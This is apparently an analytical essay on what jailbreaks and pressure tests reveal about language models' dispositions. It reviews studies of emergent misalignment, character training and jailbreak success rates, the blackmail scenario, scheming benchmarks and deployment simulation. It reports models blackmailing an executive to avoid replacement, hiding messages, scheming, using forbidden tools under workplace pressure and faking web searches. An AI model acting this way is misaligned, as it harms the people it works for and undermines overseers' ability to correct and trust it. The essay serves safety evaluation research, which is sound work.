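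It's hard to tell from a prompt's wording whether it will have this effect. Kwon and colleagues took the network's activations under each new prompt, before it had written any of its answer, and compared them with its activations during training. In the smaller model, the similarity between the two had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly a prompt brought the misalignment back, against 0.67 for similarity of wording and meaning. Activation similarity is one way to group prompts as Mischel grouped situations. The evidence is only correlational and comes from two models in one family.

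The result also complicates the bottom row of the clerk's table. Good behaviour is evidence of a sound disposition only if a model with a bad one would have behaved worse on the same questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90 percent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. With an instruction to format its answers like code, the rate was 25 percent. A clean result on the ordinary questions was therefore almost no evidence of whether a model had this problem.

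An excuse seems to limit what a model learns more effectively when it really explains the act. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on false answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 wrote some of these answers when instructed to answer wrongly, and a different model wrote the others. When later given the same instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions about 12 percent of the time if it had trained on its own lies, and about 22 percent if it had trained on the other model's. If it had trained on its own lies, instructions that only resembled the original had no effect. But this didn't hold for every model the researchers tried.

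These experiments show that the circumstances of an act affect what a model learns from it, much as excuses affect what we conclude about people. They don't show that a jailbreak reveals bad character in a model that hasn't had such training. In emergent misalignment, training on acts that someone else wrote changes the model's weights and produces the disposition. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the question is whether the disposition was already there. Similarly, evidence that theft can make a clerk dishonest wouldn't show that a clerk who stole was dishonest beforehand.

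### Character as a latent variable

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connect training with prompting more directly in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They argue that emergent misalignment happens because a model acquires a character, a lasting tendency that affects its behaviour across many tasks. They call character a latent variable because nobody observes it directly, and they distinguish it from a persona, which is how the character appears in a particular conversation. A model could therefore have a bad character and behave well until something activates it.

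Researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. The questions stayed the same, but the answers displayed one of three characters: malicious, sycophantic, or prone to confidently making things up. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on answers that were simply wrong. The models trained on malicious answers also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and they kept almost all of their general knowledge. The models trained on wrong answers lost more of their knowledge but showed almost no malice.

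Su and colleagues conclude that the character in the examples matters more than the errors. They may be right, but their comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice produced misalignment in up to 40 percent of answers. Advice can be wrong because the adviser is ignorant or doesn't care what happens to you, and the two sets of examples may have differed in which they suggested.

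The jailbreak experiment supplies both numbers in the likelihood ratio. Su and colleagues wrote prompts that suited each trained character and combined them with 100 harmful instructions. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was detailed enough to use.

| Model | Malicious | Sycophantic | Inventive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, after character training | 76% | 56% | 72% |
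| Qwen, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, after character training | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The likelihood ratio for Llama and the malicious character is 76. If one of ten copies of Llama had been through the malicious training, and one of these attacks succeeded on a copy picked at random, the probability that it was the trained copy would rise from 10 to about 89 percent. These prompts are more like the acquaintance's quiet request than the gun, because a sound model almost always resists them.

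Su and colleagues also looked for a direction in the Qwen model's activations that corresponds to malice. Successful jailbreaks shifted the trained model's activations strongly in this direction, while direct harmful requests that it refused left them near their usual position. The researchers accept that this evidence is correlational. It fits the idea that the jailbreaks activated a character the model had learned, but the shift might have accompanied the harmful answers without causing them.

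Some of the increase could instead be due to a general weakening of refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that even a little further training on harmless examples can have this effect, and Su and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, not with models that had received the same amount of harmless training. Another of their experiments makes it less likely that this explains the whole increase. Models trained to display a bad character only after a trigger word still refused between 92 and 97 percent of harmful requests when the word was absent.

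Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show which bad character a jailbroken model has. The attacks worked on all three kinds of trained model, using prompts written for each kind. A successful attack may therefore be good evidence that something is wrong with a model but poor evidence that the problem is malice rather than a wish to please. The high ratio also applies only to these prompts and these two models. An attack that also works on most sound models would have a ratio close to 1, as in the gun example.

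### If every model can be led to the same act

The extreme case would be an act that every model can be led to perform. The theorem raised in the forum debate may seem to show that such acts are common, but it holds only within the limits of its framework, which matter a good deal. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved it in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, and their abstract applies it, within those limits, to any behaviour with a "finite probability".

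The framework gives every sentence a score for some type of behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. It describes the model as a probability distribution P over text, made up of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where α > 0.

The main theorem makes two assumptions about the bad part. First, whatever prompt comes before it, its expected score is no higher than some negative number γ. Second, it stays distinguishable from the good part. However many sentences we have already drawn from P₋, the two parts' predictions for the next sentence still differ, on average, by more than a fixed amount β. (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the bad part and the good part give to the next sentence, when the bad part produces it.)

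If both assumptions hold, then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score for its next sentence is below γ + ε. A prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is long enough. With illustrative values of two in a billion for α, 10 for β and 0.1 for ε, three sentences would do.

The theorem doesn't cover every behaviour with a positive probability. For example, a model might insult the user in one sentence out of a thousand, at random, whatever the conversation has been about. No prompt can make this model's insults more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no part of the model with a fixed positive weight stays insulting in every context. The theorem also doesn't show that a prompt can get a particular dangerous answer out of a model, since its conclusion is about the average score of the next sentence. It also leaves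 out filters and other software around the model.

Whether real models meet the assumptions is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, and its behaviour deteriorated over a few sentences much as their formula predicts. But nobody knows how to extract the good and bad parts from a real model, so the researchers used separately trained models as stand-ins for them.

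The theorem uses the same arithmetic as the clerk's odds. Before any prompt, the odds of the bad part are α to 1 − α. A prompt multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability under the bad part to its probability under the good part. If α were 10 percent, a prompt 90 times as likely under the bad part would raise that part's weight to 91 percent. But the clerk provided the evidence about himself by opening the safe, whereas here the attacker provides it by writing the prompt. The new weight describes how the model will continue that text, not how it was disposed to behave before the attacker arrived.

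Suppose every model could be led to the same act by some prompt. The probability that such a prompt exists would then be 1 whether a model was well or badly disposed, so discovering that it exists wouldn't help us tell a good model from a bad one. If we had thought there was a 10 percent chance that a model was badly disposed, we should still think so afterwards. The discovery would matter for security, though, because an attacker might find the prompt too.

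The length of the shortest successful prompt might still help, since the theorem guarantees success with a shorter prompt when the bad part has more weight. But the guaranteed length also depends on β, how sharply the bad part differs from the good, so a model whose bad part has far less weight can have a shorter guaranteed length. With ε at 0.1 again, the formula gives about 8.3 sentences if the bad part has a weight of one in a hundred and β is 1, but about 4.9 if the weight is one in a billion and β is 5.

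Something like this may happen in practice. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times higher in Llama 2 after it had been trained to behave well than before. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for an attacker to bring out, because it separates bad behaviour more sharply from good behaviour.

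## Experiments that separate a propensity from susceptibility to crafted prompts

If some prompt can lead even a well-behaved model to misbehave, a test designed to produce misbehaviour is hard to interpret. Suppose a bank inspector wants to know whether a clerk would betray a customer to keep his job. He tries one story after another on the clerk, always including a threat of dismissal, until the clerk betrays the customer. The clerk may care more about his job than about the customer, or he may be easy to lead, in which case some other story would have worked without the threat.

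These explanations predict different behaviour. A clerk who wants to keep his job will behave better once the job is safe, and he won't betray anyone if that couldn't save it. A clerk who is easily led may give in to a story about a sick aunt. The inspector can tell the two clerks apart by changing one thing at a time, and researchers have begun to test language models this way.

### The blackmail scenario

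The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues. Models acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. In one scenario, the assistant has a goal to pursue for the company and learns that an executive plans to replace it. The emails also reveal that he is having an affair, so the assistant can threaten to expose him unless he backs down, though nobody tells it to. Models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail, according to Mao's summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). In a more extreme scenario, some withheld an action that would have saved a life.

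Lynch and colleagues also varied whether the assistant faced a threat of replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's. Threats and conflicts both made misconduct more common. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) found effects in the same direction in *Propensity Inference*, a larger study at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario to bring out the misconduct, and they listed the adjustments. This weakens the result as evidence of a motive, even though a model that wants to survive should behave worse when someone threatens to replace it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that the scenario left the model no other way to reach its goal, put it under strong pressure and encouraged blackmail in other ways. They conclude that the scenario shows models can behave unethically but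 is little evidence of how readily they would do so in a less contrived situation.

Summerfield and colleagues compare such research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, was learning to make sentences. When he reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Researchers who write a scenario full of reasons to commit blackmail may be prompting a model in a similar way.

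They also complain that an alarming story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better. Nobody would worry about that, but a model told both to finish a task and to shut down is in a similar position. The dessert version would make a good control. If models waver equally often in both cases, conflicting instructions are enough to explain the result. If they resist shutdown far more often than they waver over dessert, something about shutdown itself affects their behavior.

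A researcher who worked on the blackmail study replied that the study was red-teaming, in which testers look for any failure of a safeguard, and that the write-up made this clear. A single case of blackmail refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, so no control group is needed to refute it. But the researcher agreed that controls are needed to measure a propensity, because anyone can produce any propensity in a model by instructing it.

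Summerfield and colleagues add that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't shown us what he wants or how he behaves off stage. This argument is close to the role-play view of jailbreaks. The comparison is less convincing here, because the model was playing an AI assistant that handled a company's email, and companies do use models for that.

The blackmail scenario has also become less useful with age. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a repeat of it, along with a related scenario about corporate espionage. The models clearly refused to leak the files in the espionage scenario, and they refused or hedged in the blackmail one. The paper concludes that a real test will need harder scenarios that are less widely known. A model that behaves well in a famous test may have better values or may have learned about the test.

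### Why changes tell more than rates

Järviniemi and colleagues designed their study partly to answer Summerfield's criticisms. They measure how much a model's rate of misbehavior changes when one feature of the situation changes, and mostly set aside the rate itself.

Suppose one model commits blackmail in 40 percent of runs with a threat of replacement and 38 percent without it. Another does so in 10 percent of runs with the threat and 1 percent without it. The first model is worse overall, but the threat barely changes how often it commits blackmail. Only the second gives us reason to suspect self-preservation. The 40 percent rate is weak evidence of that motive, because a model without it could easily reach the same rate.

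Changing the scenario also helps explain why a new model misbehaves less than an old one. If the new model interferes less with its own shutdown, it may care less about surviving, or it may be less willing to interfere with any procedure people set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when the threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing cases where interference could save the model with cases where it couldn't.

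In their own data, the rate of misbehavior depends heavily on the setting. GPT-5 misbehaved in 678 of 2,248 runs in one environment and in none of 5,309 runs in the other ten. Misbehaving there meant failing to flag a mistaken automated decision when compiling a review, and the researchers think confusion about the task explains some of these cases. We could infer very little about GPT-5's motives from an average over all eleven environments.

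### Circular analysis

Such comparisons are difficult because misconduct is rare. In the first versions of their tests, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none, so they revised the tests until some appeared. This risks circular analysis, in which researchers select a test because it gave a certain result and then treat that result as a discovery.

For example, suppose that threats make no difference to a model, but that one scenario in twenty leads it to blackmail someone because of some quirk in the wording as a whole. A researcher writes scenarios containing a threat until one of them produces blackmail, then deletes the threat. Since this gives her a new text, there is a 19 in 20 chance that the blackmail disappears, just as there would be if she had deleted an irrelevant paragraph instead. When it disappears, she wrongly concludes that the model was trying to save itself.

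When Järviniemi and colleagues revised an environment, they tried each change on randomly chosen models and on random combinations of the features they meant to study, so that some versions had a threat and others didn't. These precautions weren't perfect, because three quarters of the runs included some kind of threat and, where the environment allowed it, three quarters included a goal conflict. Revisions that happened to suit those versions would make threats and conflicts look more important than they are. The researchers don't consider this a major problem.

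Other recent studies are more exposed to it. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. Its 400 scenarios gave the model a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, and were selected because at least one of four models schemed in them. Models schemed in roughly 74 to 81 percent of runs with the goal but no hint, and in 22 to 32 percent with neither. Workplace-style pressure without a goal added only 2 to 8 percentage points.

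We should expect some of the drop because the scenarios kept were ones that had worked with a goal. Selection probably doesn't explain all of it, since o1 and Qwen3-8B also showed a large drop and neither was used to select the scenarios. But the rates themselves deserve little trust. When Ruan and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels, it caught every case of scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83.03 percent. This is only possible if the judge labelled every innocent run in the sample as scheming.

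Hopman, Elstner and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*. They found almost no scheming in four realistic settings, so they chose a model and a prompt that together produced scheming 59 percent of the time. Removing the threat of deletion reduced the rate to 3 percent, and making the model's work less decisive reduced it to 7 percent. Self-preservation could explain both drops, but not why removing a single file-editing tool also reduced the rate to 7 percent when the rate was 63 percent with all the tools removed. The tool results make the effect of the threat harder to interpret.

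### Twelve factors in eleven environments

The UK study is the most thorough attempt so far to avoid these problems. Järviniemi and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and built 11 environments in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about AI. The researchers call such acts unsanctioned rather than misaligned, because a model might do them for innocent reasons.

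They varied 12 features of these environments independently, except in a few cases where a feature didn't fit. Six are strategic, meaning they affect whether misconduct would help the model achieve its goals. The choice of these six draws on the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation, because those means help with almost any goal.

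| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding misconduct |
| Whether its goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act alone or consult people |
| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions about how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misconduct would succeed | Date of the scenario |
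| Whether its reasoning is supposedly private | Label that marks its written reasoning |

The researchers ran 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta a total of 628,653 times. The most recent were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026. Another model classified each run using a description of the particular act, and flagged unsanctioned behaviour in 21 percent of the runs.

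To separate the effects of the factors, Järviniemi and colleagues used logistic regression. For a given model and environment, it gives the probability of an unsanctioned act as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)).

The number *b* sets the starting rate. Each *c* depends on the setting of one factor and is positive if that setting makes misconduct more likely. The curve has the same shape as the one item response theory uses for test-takers. The researchers estimated each number from the data, with a range of uncertainty.

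The results are easiest to read as odds ratios. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, which raises a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, 33 percent to 50 percent, or 96 percent to 98 percent. In the blackmail example, the threat has an odds ratio of only about 1.1 for the model whose rate rises from 38 to 40 percent, but 11 for the one whose rate rises from 1 to 10 percent.

Odds ratios allow a fairer comparison between models with different starting rates. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 50 to 54 percent are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5.2 and the second by less than 1.2. A model that almost never misbehaves until it is threatened has changed more than one that already misbehaved half the time.

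The equation assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. That may be wrong, since a threat might matter only if the model thinks misconduct would remove it. The researchers checked how much of the predictable variation the equation captured in a few combinations of model and environment. It captured about half on average after they added details specific to each environment, and often much less with the 12 factors alone.

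### What changed the models' behaviour

Four factors, two of them strategic, had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone.

Järviniemi and colleagues also calculated how much of the explained variation in each model's behaviour was due to strategic factors. They averaged the improvement in predictions from using the six strategic factors alone and the improvement from adding them to the six non-strategic factors. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all twelve by 100. Adding the strategic factors to the others then improves the fit by 50, so their average contribution is 55 of the 100 units, or 55 percent.

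For the real models, the share was slightly over half, and most models fell between 30 and 70 percent. Six of the 23 had too little data for a useful estimate. The researchers aren't sure whether half is high or low, but they conclude that strategic considerations matter enough that anyone predicting a model's behaviour should account for them.

The figure of half may overstate how far the models were acting strategically, because a model can respond to a stated goal just by following instructions. One of the goal instructions told the model to put practical results ahead of abstract principles and to be wary of anything that could harm the company's interests. A model that breaks a rule after reading this may be obeying its employer too readily, with no plan of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that their division of the factors was a judgement call.

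A better way to test whether a model is acting strategically is to vary whether misconduct would succeed and whether anyone would check. A clerk who would betray a customer to save his job has no reason to do it if his employer has already replaced him. Whether misconduct would succeed had only a small effect on the models, which the researchers take as some evidence that consequences weren't strongly driving their behaviour. However, they note that they often mentioned this factor more subtly than threats and conflicts, which could take up several paragraphs. They also don't know what the models believed about their chances of success. The prospect of human review had inconsistent effects.

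Threats, familiar from the blackmail scenario, also had less consistent effects than goals. When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly changed how often a particular model misbehaved in a particular environment, it increased misconduct 92 percent of the time. The researchers think this consistency reflects a general propensity rather than a quirk of a few models or settings.

More capable models tended to respond more to goal conflict, but not to strategic factors as a group. The effect of goal conflict was especially large in the Claude 4.5 models. Much of it came from an environment in which a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user to clarify when there was one, and the judge counted this as failing to do what the user wanted. Asking may have been reasonable, so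 this trend isn't good evidence that more capable models have worse motives.

The researchers admit several other limits. They revised the environments to bring out misconduct, so the results may not carry over to normal use. The Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they might be in a test. Many of the unsanctioned acts were much milder than blackmail, and a model that hides a message won't necessarily do anything worse. Above all, the study measured behaviour without modelling what the systems believed or were trying to achieve, so it can't show directly whether any of them was scheming.

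### Ordinary workplace pressure

The UK study included only a few kinds of pressure. *PropensityBench* applies six kinds to each of 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy or extend themselves. These include pressures that make employees cut corners, such as deadlines, financial losses and shortages of equipment, as well as threats to the model, offers of more power and hints that nobody is checking.

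In every scenario, an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it, a safe one and a harmful one that the rules forbid. Its instructions explain this and describe the damage the harmful tool would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its fault. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool. During the run, it receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people.

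The researchers tested 12 models. They repeated the test after giving the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name, without changing what it did or removing the warning. The percentages show how often a model used the harmful tool.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, innocent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
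| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved almost identically without pressure but very differently under it. A trick that happened to defeat one model is unlikely to explain the difference, because the pressures came in many scenarios and the messages described ordinary problems at work.

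The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 percent probably exaggerates the effect of pressure. The figure without pressure covers only the first stage of a run, while the figure with pressure counts any use of the harmful tool in up to thirteen stages. A model with a 2 percent chance of using the tool at each stage, whatever the messages contained, would use it in about 23 percent of complete runs, and pressure would seem to have raised the rate from 2 percent. More than 90 percent of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages mattered. But GPT-4o gave up at about half of the stages and started working again after each new message. A control with the same number of neutral reminders would show how much of the increase was due to pressure.

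The comparison using innocent tool names is cleaner because the runs were otherwise alike. Innocent names raised average misuse by 17.3 percentage points and almost quadrupled o4-mini's rate. The models were relying partly on alarming words to recognise a harmful act, even though their instructions told them which tool was harmful. Yet when the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use that tool, the models answered "no" in more than 99 percent of cases.

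The evidence that general capability is a poor guide to behaviour under pressure comes from comparing that behaviour with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. The correlation across 12 models was only about 0.10. With so few models, the true correlation could, by the usual calculation, be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. So the result gives no reason to expect more capable models to behave better under pressure, but it doesn't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

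### Which view of jailbreaks predicted this

None of these experiments used jailbreaks, so they test the competing views of jailbroken output only indirectly. The results best fit the view that models have weak values. If training has given a model only a weak commitment to avoiding harm, a deadline or an impatient manager should sometimes be enough to make it break a rule it knows, as happened in *PropensityBench*. The effect of the innocent names also fits Millière's claim that models learn responses to particular kinds of input rather than a general concern about harm.

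Weak values are different from a strong desire for something bad. If a model badly wanted to survive, its behavior should depend on whether misconduct would work, but in the UK study this made little difference. The behavior it found looks more like that of an employee who puts the task ahead of the rules than that of one with a secret plan.

Those who believe that jailbroken output isn't the Assistant's own conduct would expect little misconduct when nobody has replaced, deceived or impaired the Assistant. The near-zero rates that Hopman and colleagues found in realistic settings support this prediction, as do the early versions of the UK tests. *PropensityBench* is harder for them to explain, because its agents had a job much like the Assistant's usual work and clear warnings about the harmful tool. A defender could reply that a long series of failures and demands gradually pulls a model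 away from the Assistant. Researchers could check this by measuring the model's position on the Assistant Axis throughout a run.

An if-then profile fits these results better than the view that models have no settled character. That view correctly predicts that behaviour will depend heavily on the prompt, and the strange effect of removing one tool in the experiment by Hopman and colleagues is the kind of result it predicts. But if nothing stable lay behind the variation, a goal conflict should have increased misconduct in some settings and reduced it in others. Instead, when a conflict had a clear effect, it nearly always increased misconduct, even though rates of misconduct varied widely between environments. Changing the label on the model's reasoning did almost nothing.

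## Whether behaviour under pressure predicts ordinary behaviour

Suppose a bank inspector threatens clerks with dismissal to find out how they will treat customers on ordinary days. If a clerk betrays a customer because he habitually puts his job first, the habit should also show in other situations, such as when he has to report his own mistake. If it never does, the inspector has mostly learned how the clerk reacts to that test.

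Järviniemi and colleagues compared tests with other tests in their work on threats and goal conflicts. Developers also have records of how their models treat real users, so they can check whether a test predicted how a model behaved after release.

### Simulating a release

In June 2026 OpenAI published the largest check of this kind, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a method called deployment simulation. They took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, removed anything that identified the user, and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The next model due for release then wrote the reply. Another AI model graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the rate of each kind to forecast its rate after release.

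The 20 categories include harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model hasn't. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For the newest, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

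Most forecasts were fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If something happened 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or about 7.

### Prompts that had caused failures before

OpenAI's usual safety tests include Challenging Prompts, a set of prompts from real use that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on nine categories of harmful content across three releases. They checked whether each method correctly predicted if a category would become more or less common with each new model.

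| Cases | Number | Challenging Prompts correct | Simulation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed at least 1.5 times | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| The same, without extremism | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| All cases | 27 | 16 | 20 |
| All cases, without extremism | 24 | 16 | 17 |

When the real rate had changed a lot, the challenging prompts did little better than chance. But three of their six misses were on extremism, where no model gave a bad answer to any prompt. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong each time. A test that every model passes can't detect a change, but it doesn't predict one in the wrong direction either. With extremism excluded, the two methods were about equally accurate over all cases.

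Results on the prompts sometimes changed in the opposite direction to behaviour in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of bad answers to the prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, while bad answers of this kind in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. An if-then profile could explain this if GPT-5.1 handled rare, difficult requests worse than GPT-5 did and common ones better.

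OpenAI's choice of prompts may also have contributed. An earlier model had failed on each of them, so they partly reflect that model's weaknesses. A newer model may handle them all and still fail on others, just as a new bank clerk may see through the scams that fooled last year's clerks and fall for a different one.

### Where the simulation failed

The score of 12 out of 13 overstates the simulation's accuracy, because it covers only cases in which the real rate turned out to have changed a lot, and nobody knows before a release which cases those will be. Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that no rate would change from the previous model. It was closer to the real rate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

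The simulation also estimated rates better than the challenging prompts did in six of nine categories. The average difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a prediction of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they expect to be able to fix.

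Calculator hacking was also the method's most encouraging success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. Nobody had pressured the model into it, and a tester probably would not have written a scenario to provoke it.

The comparison with challenging prompts covers only harmful content, so it can't show whether difficult prompts predict dishonesty. The prompts also came from real users, whereas researchers invented the blackmail scenario and most other tests that use threats or goal conflicts. Those tests might predict ordinary behaviour better or worse than OpenAI's prompts did.

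A sample of ordinary conversations can't replace tests under pressure either, because it can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a clean result shows about rare harms. Suppose a model answers 520 prompts without doing anything harmful. If its true rate of harm is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the rate is instead either 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77, and the same result is almost no evidence for either.

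### When ordinary chats and hostile audits agree

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two of the OpenAI researchers, found much closer agreement when they compared whole models. They had 15 models from four companies write the next reply in 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and an AI judge counted the replies it classified as misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to bring out deception, self-preservation and other serious misconduct.

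Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Both methods rated the same model as better in 53 of the 55 pairs. This agreement is surprising because many of the WildChat conversations are very short, and some consist only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the correlation and don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a broad tendency that also governs behaviour in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, and measure little of the rare and serious ones. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, which could produce a high correlation even if the two kinds of behaviour were otherwise unrelated.

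The agreement is compatible with the weaker results for challenging prompts. A test under pressure may distinguish a generally careful model from a careless one but fail to predict how a particular fault will change between two versions of the same model.

Models also seem to behave consistently across different kinds of pressure. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios with features such as conflicting instructions and users who became more insistent. Models that scored well in one category, such as honesty, tended to score well in the others, though self-preservation was an exception. We would expect this if the models had fairly general dispositions. But a correlation between scenarios that all involve pressure doesn't show how the same models behave without it.

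### Tendencies that carry over to new tasks

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* used system prompts to induce propensities such as risk aversion and overclaiming in models. These propensities carried over to new tasks, though none of them was a kind of misconduct. Most models followed the prompts closely, but a few did not. One model's level of introversion or extraversion hardly changed, whatever the prompt.

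The researchers then trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They first gave it ratings of the abilities each question requires, and later added ratings of the tendencies that would help or hurt. One set of 360 questions tested overclaiming by including questions, half the total, that the accompanying text didn't answer. On this set, the added ratings usually improved the predictions by about 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

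They found a similar gain on six existing benchmarks not designed to measure tendencies, including questions from the American SAT and LSAT exams. When the program predicted results on a benchmark it had never seen, the ratings improved its score by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of 12 models. When it had already seen other questions from the same benchmark, the ratings made no significant difference.

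These gains are small, but they occur on unfamiliar tasks, where a theory of dispositions predicts them. They don't show that a willingness to blackmail people carries over in the same way, since an overconfident answer to an exam question involves no threat and breaks no rule.

### From described scenarios to agents

A tendency seen in a test may not carry over to ordinary work because the two situations differ too much. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate this with a model that its company will retire the next day. In a questionnaire, the model reads a short text that explains the situation and mentions that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive lunch plans, fire safety rules and technical files, and among them an email about an update. It would have to work out for itself that the email concerned its own replacement.

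The agent could also take many small steps, each harmless by itself, and adjust its plan as it saw the results, rather than just answer yes or no. The software around it might provide a memory and prompt it to make plans, which would change how it processed the situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, even without a jailbreak.

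This objection applies most strongly to tests that ask models what they would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young view tests like the blackmail scenario, in which the model works as an agent, more favourably, though they say nobody has shown that these tests measure what they are meant to measure. They suggest trying such a test on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. If the test often fails to catch them, a good score is weak evidence that a model will behave well.

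Sheahan and Carroll's results support the distinction between chat and agents. Six of their categories of misbehaviour were closely tied to using tools or carrying out tasks. Their forecasts of real rates for OpenAI's models, based on WildChat conversations, had errors about 37 times larger for these categories than for the rest.

Simulation can come closer to an agent's real work, but it takes much more effort. Williams and colleagues used a newer model to replay coding sessions by OpenAI staff, while another model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model was also given the original session, the code the staff had been working on and records of earlier tool use, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance.

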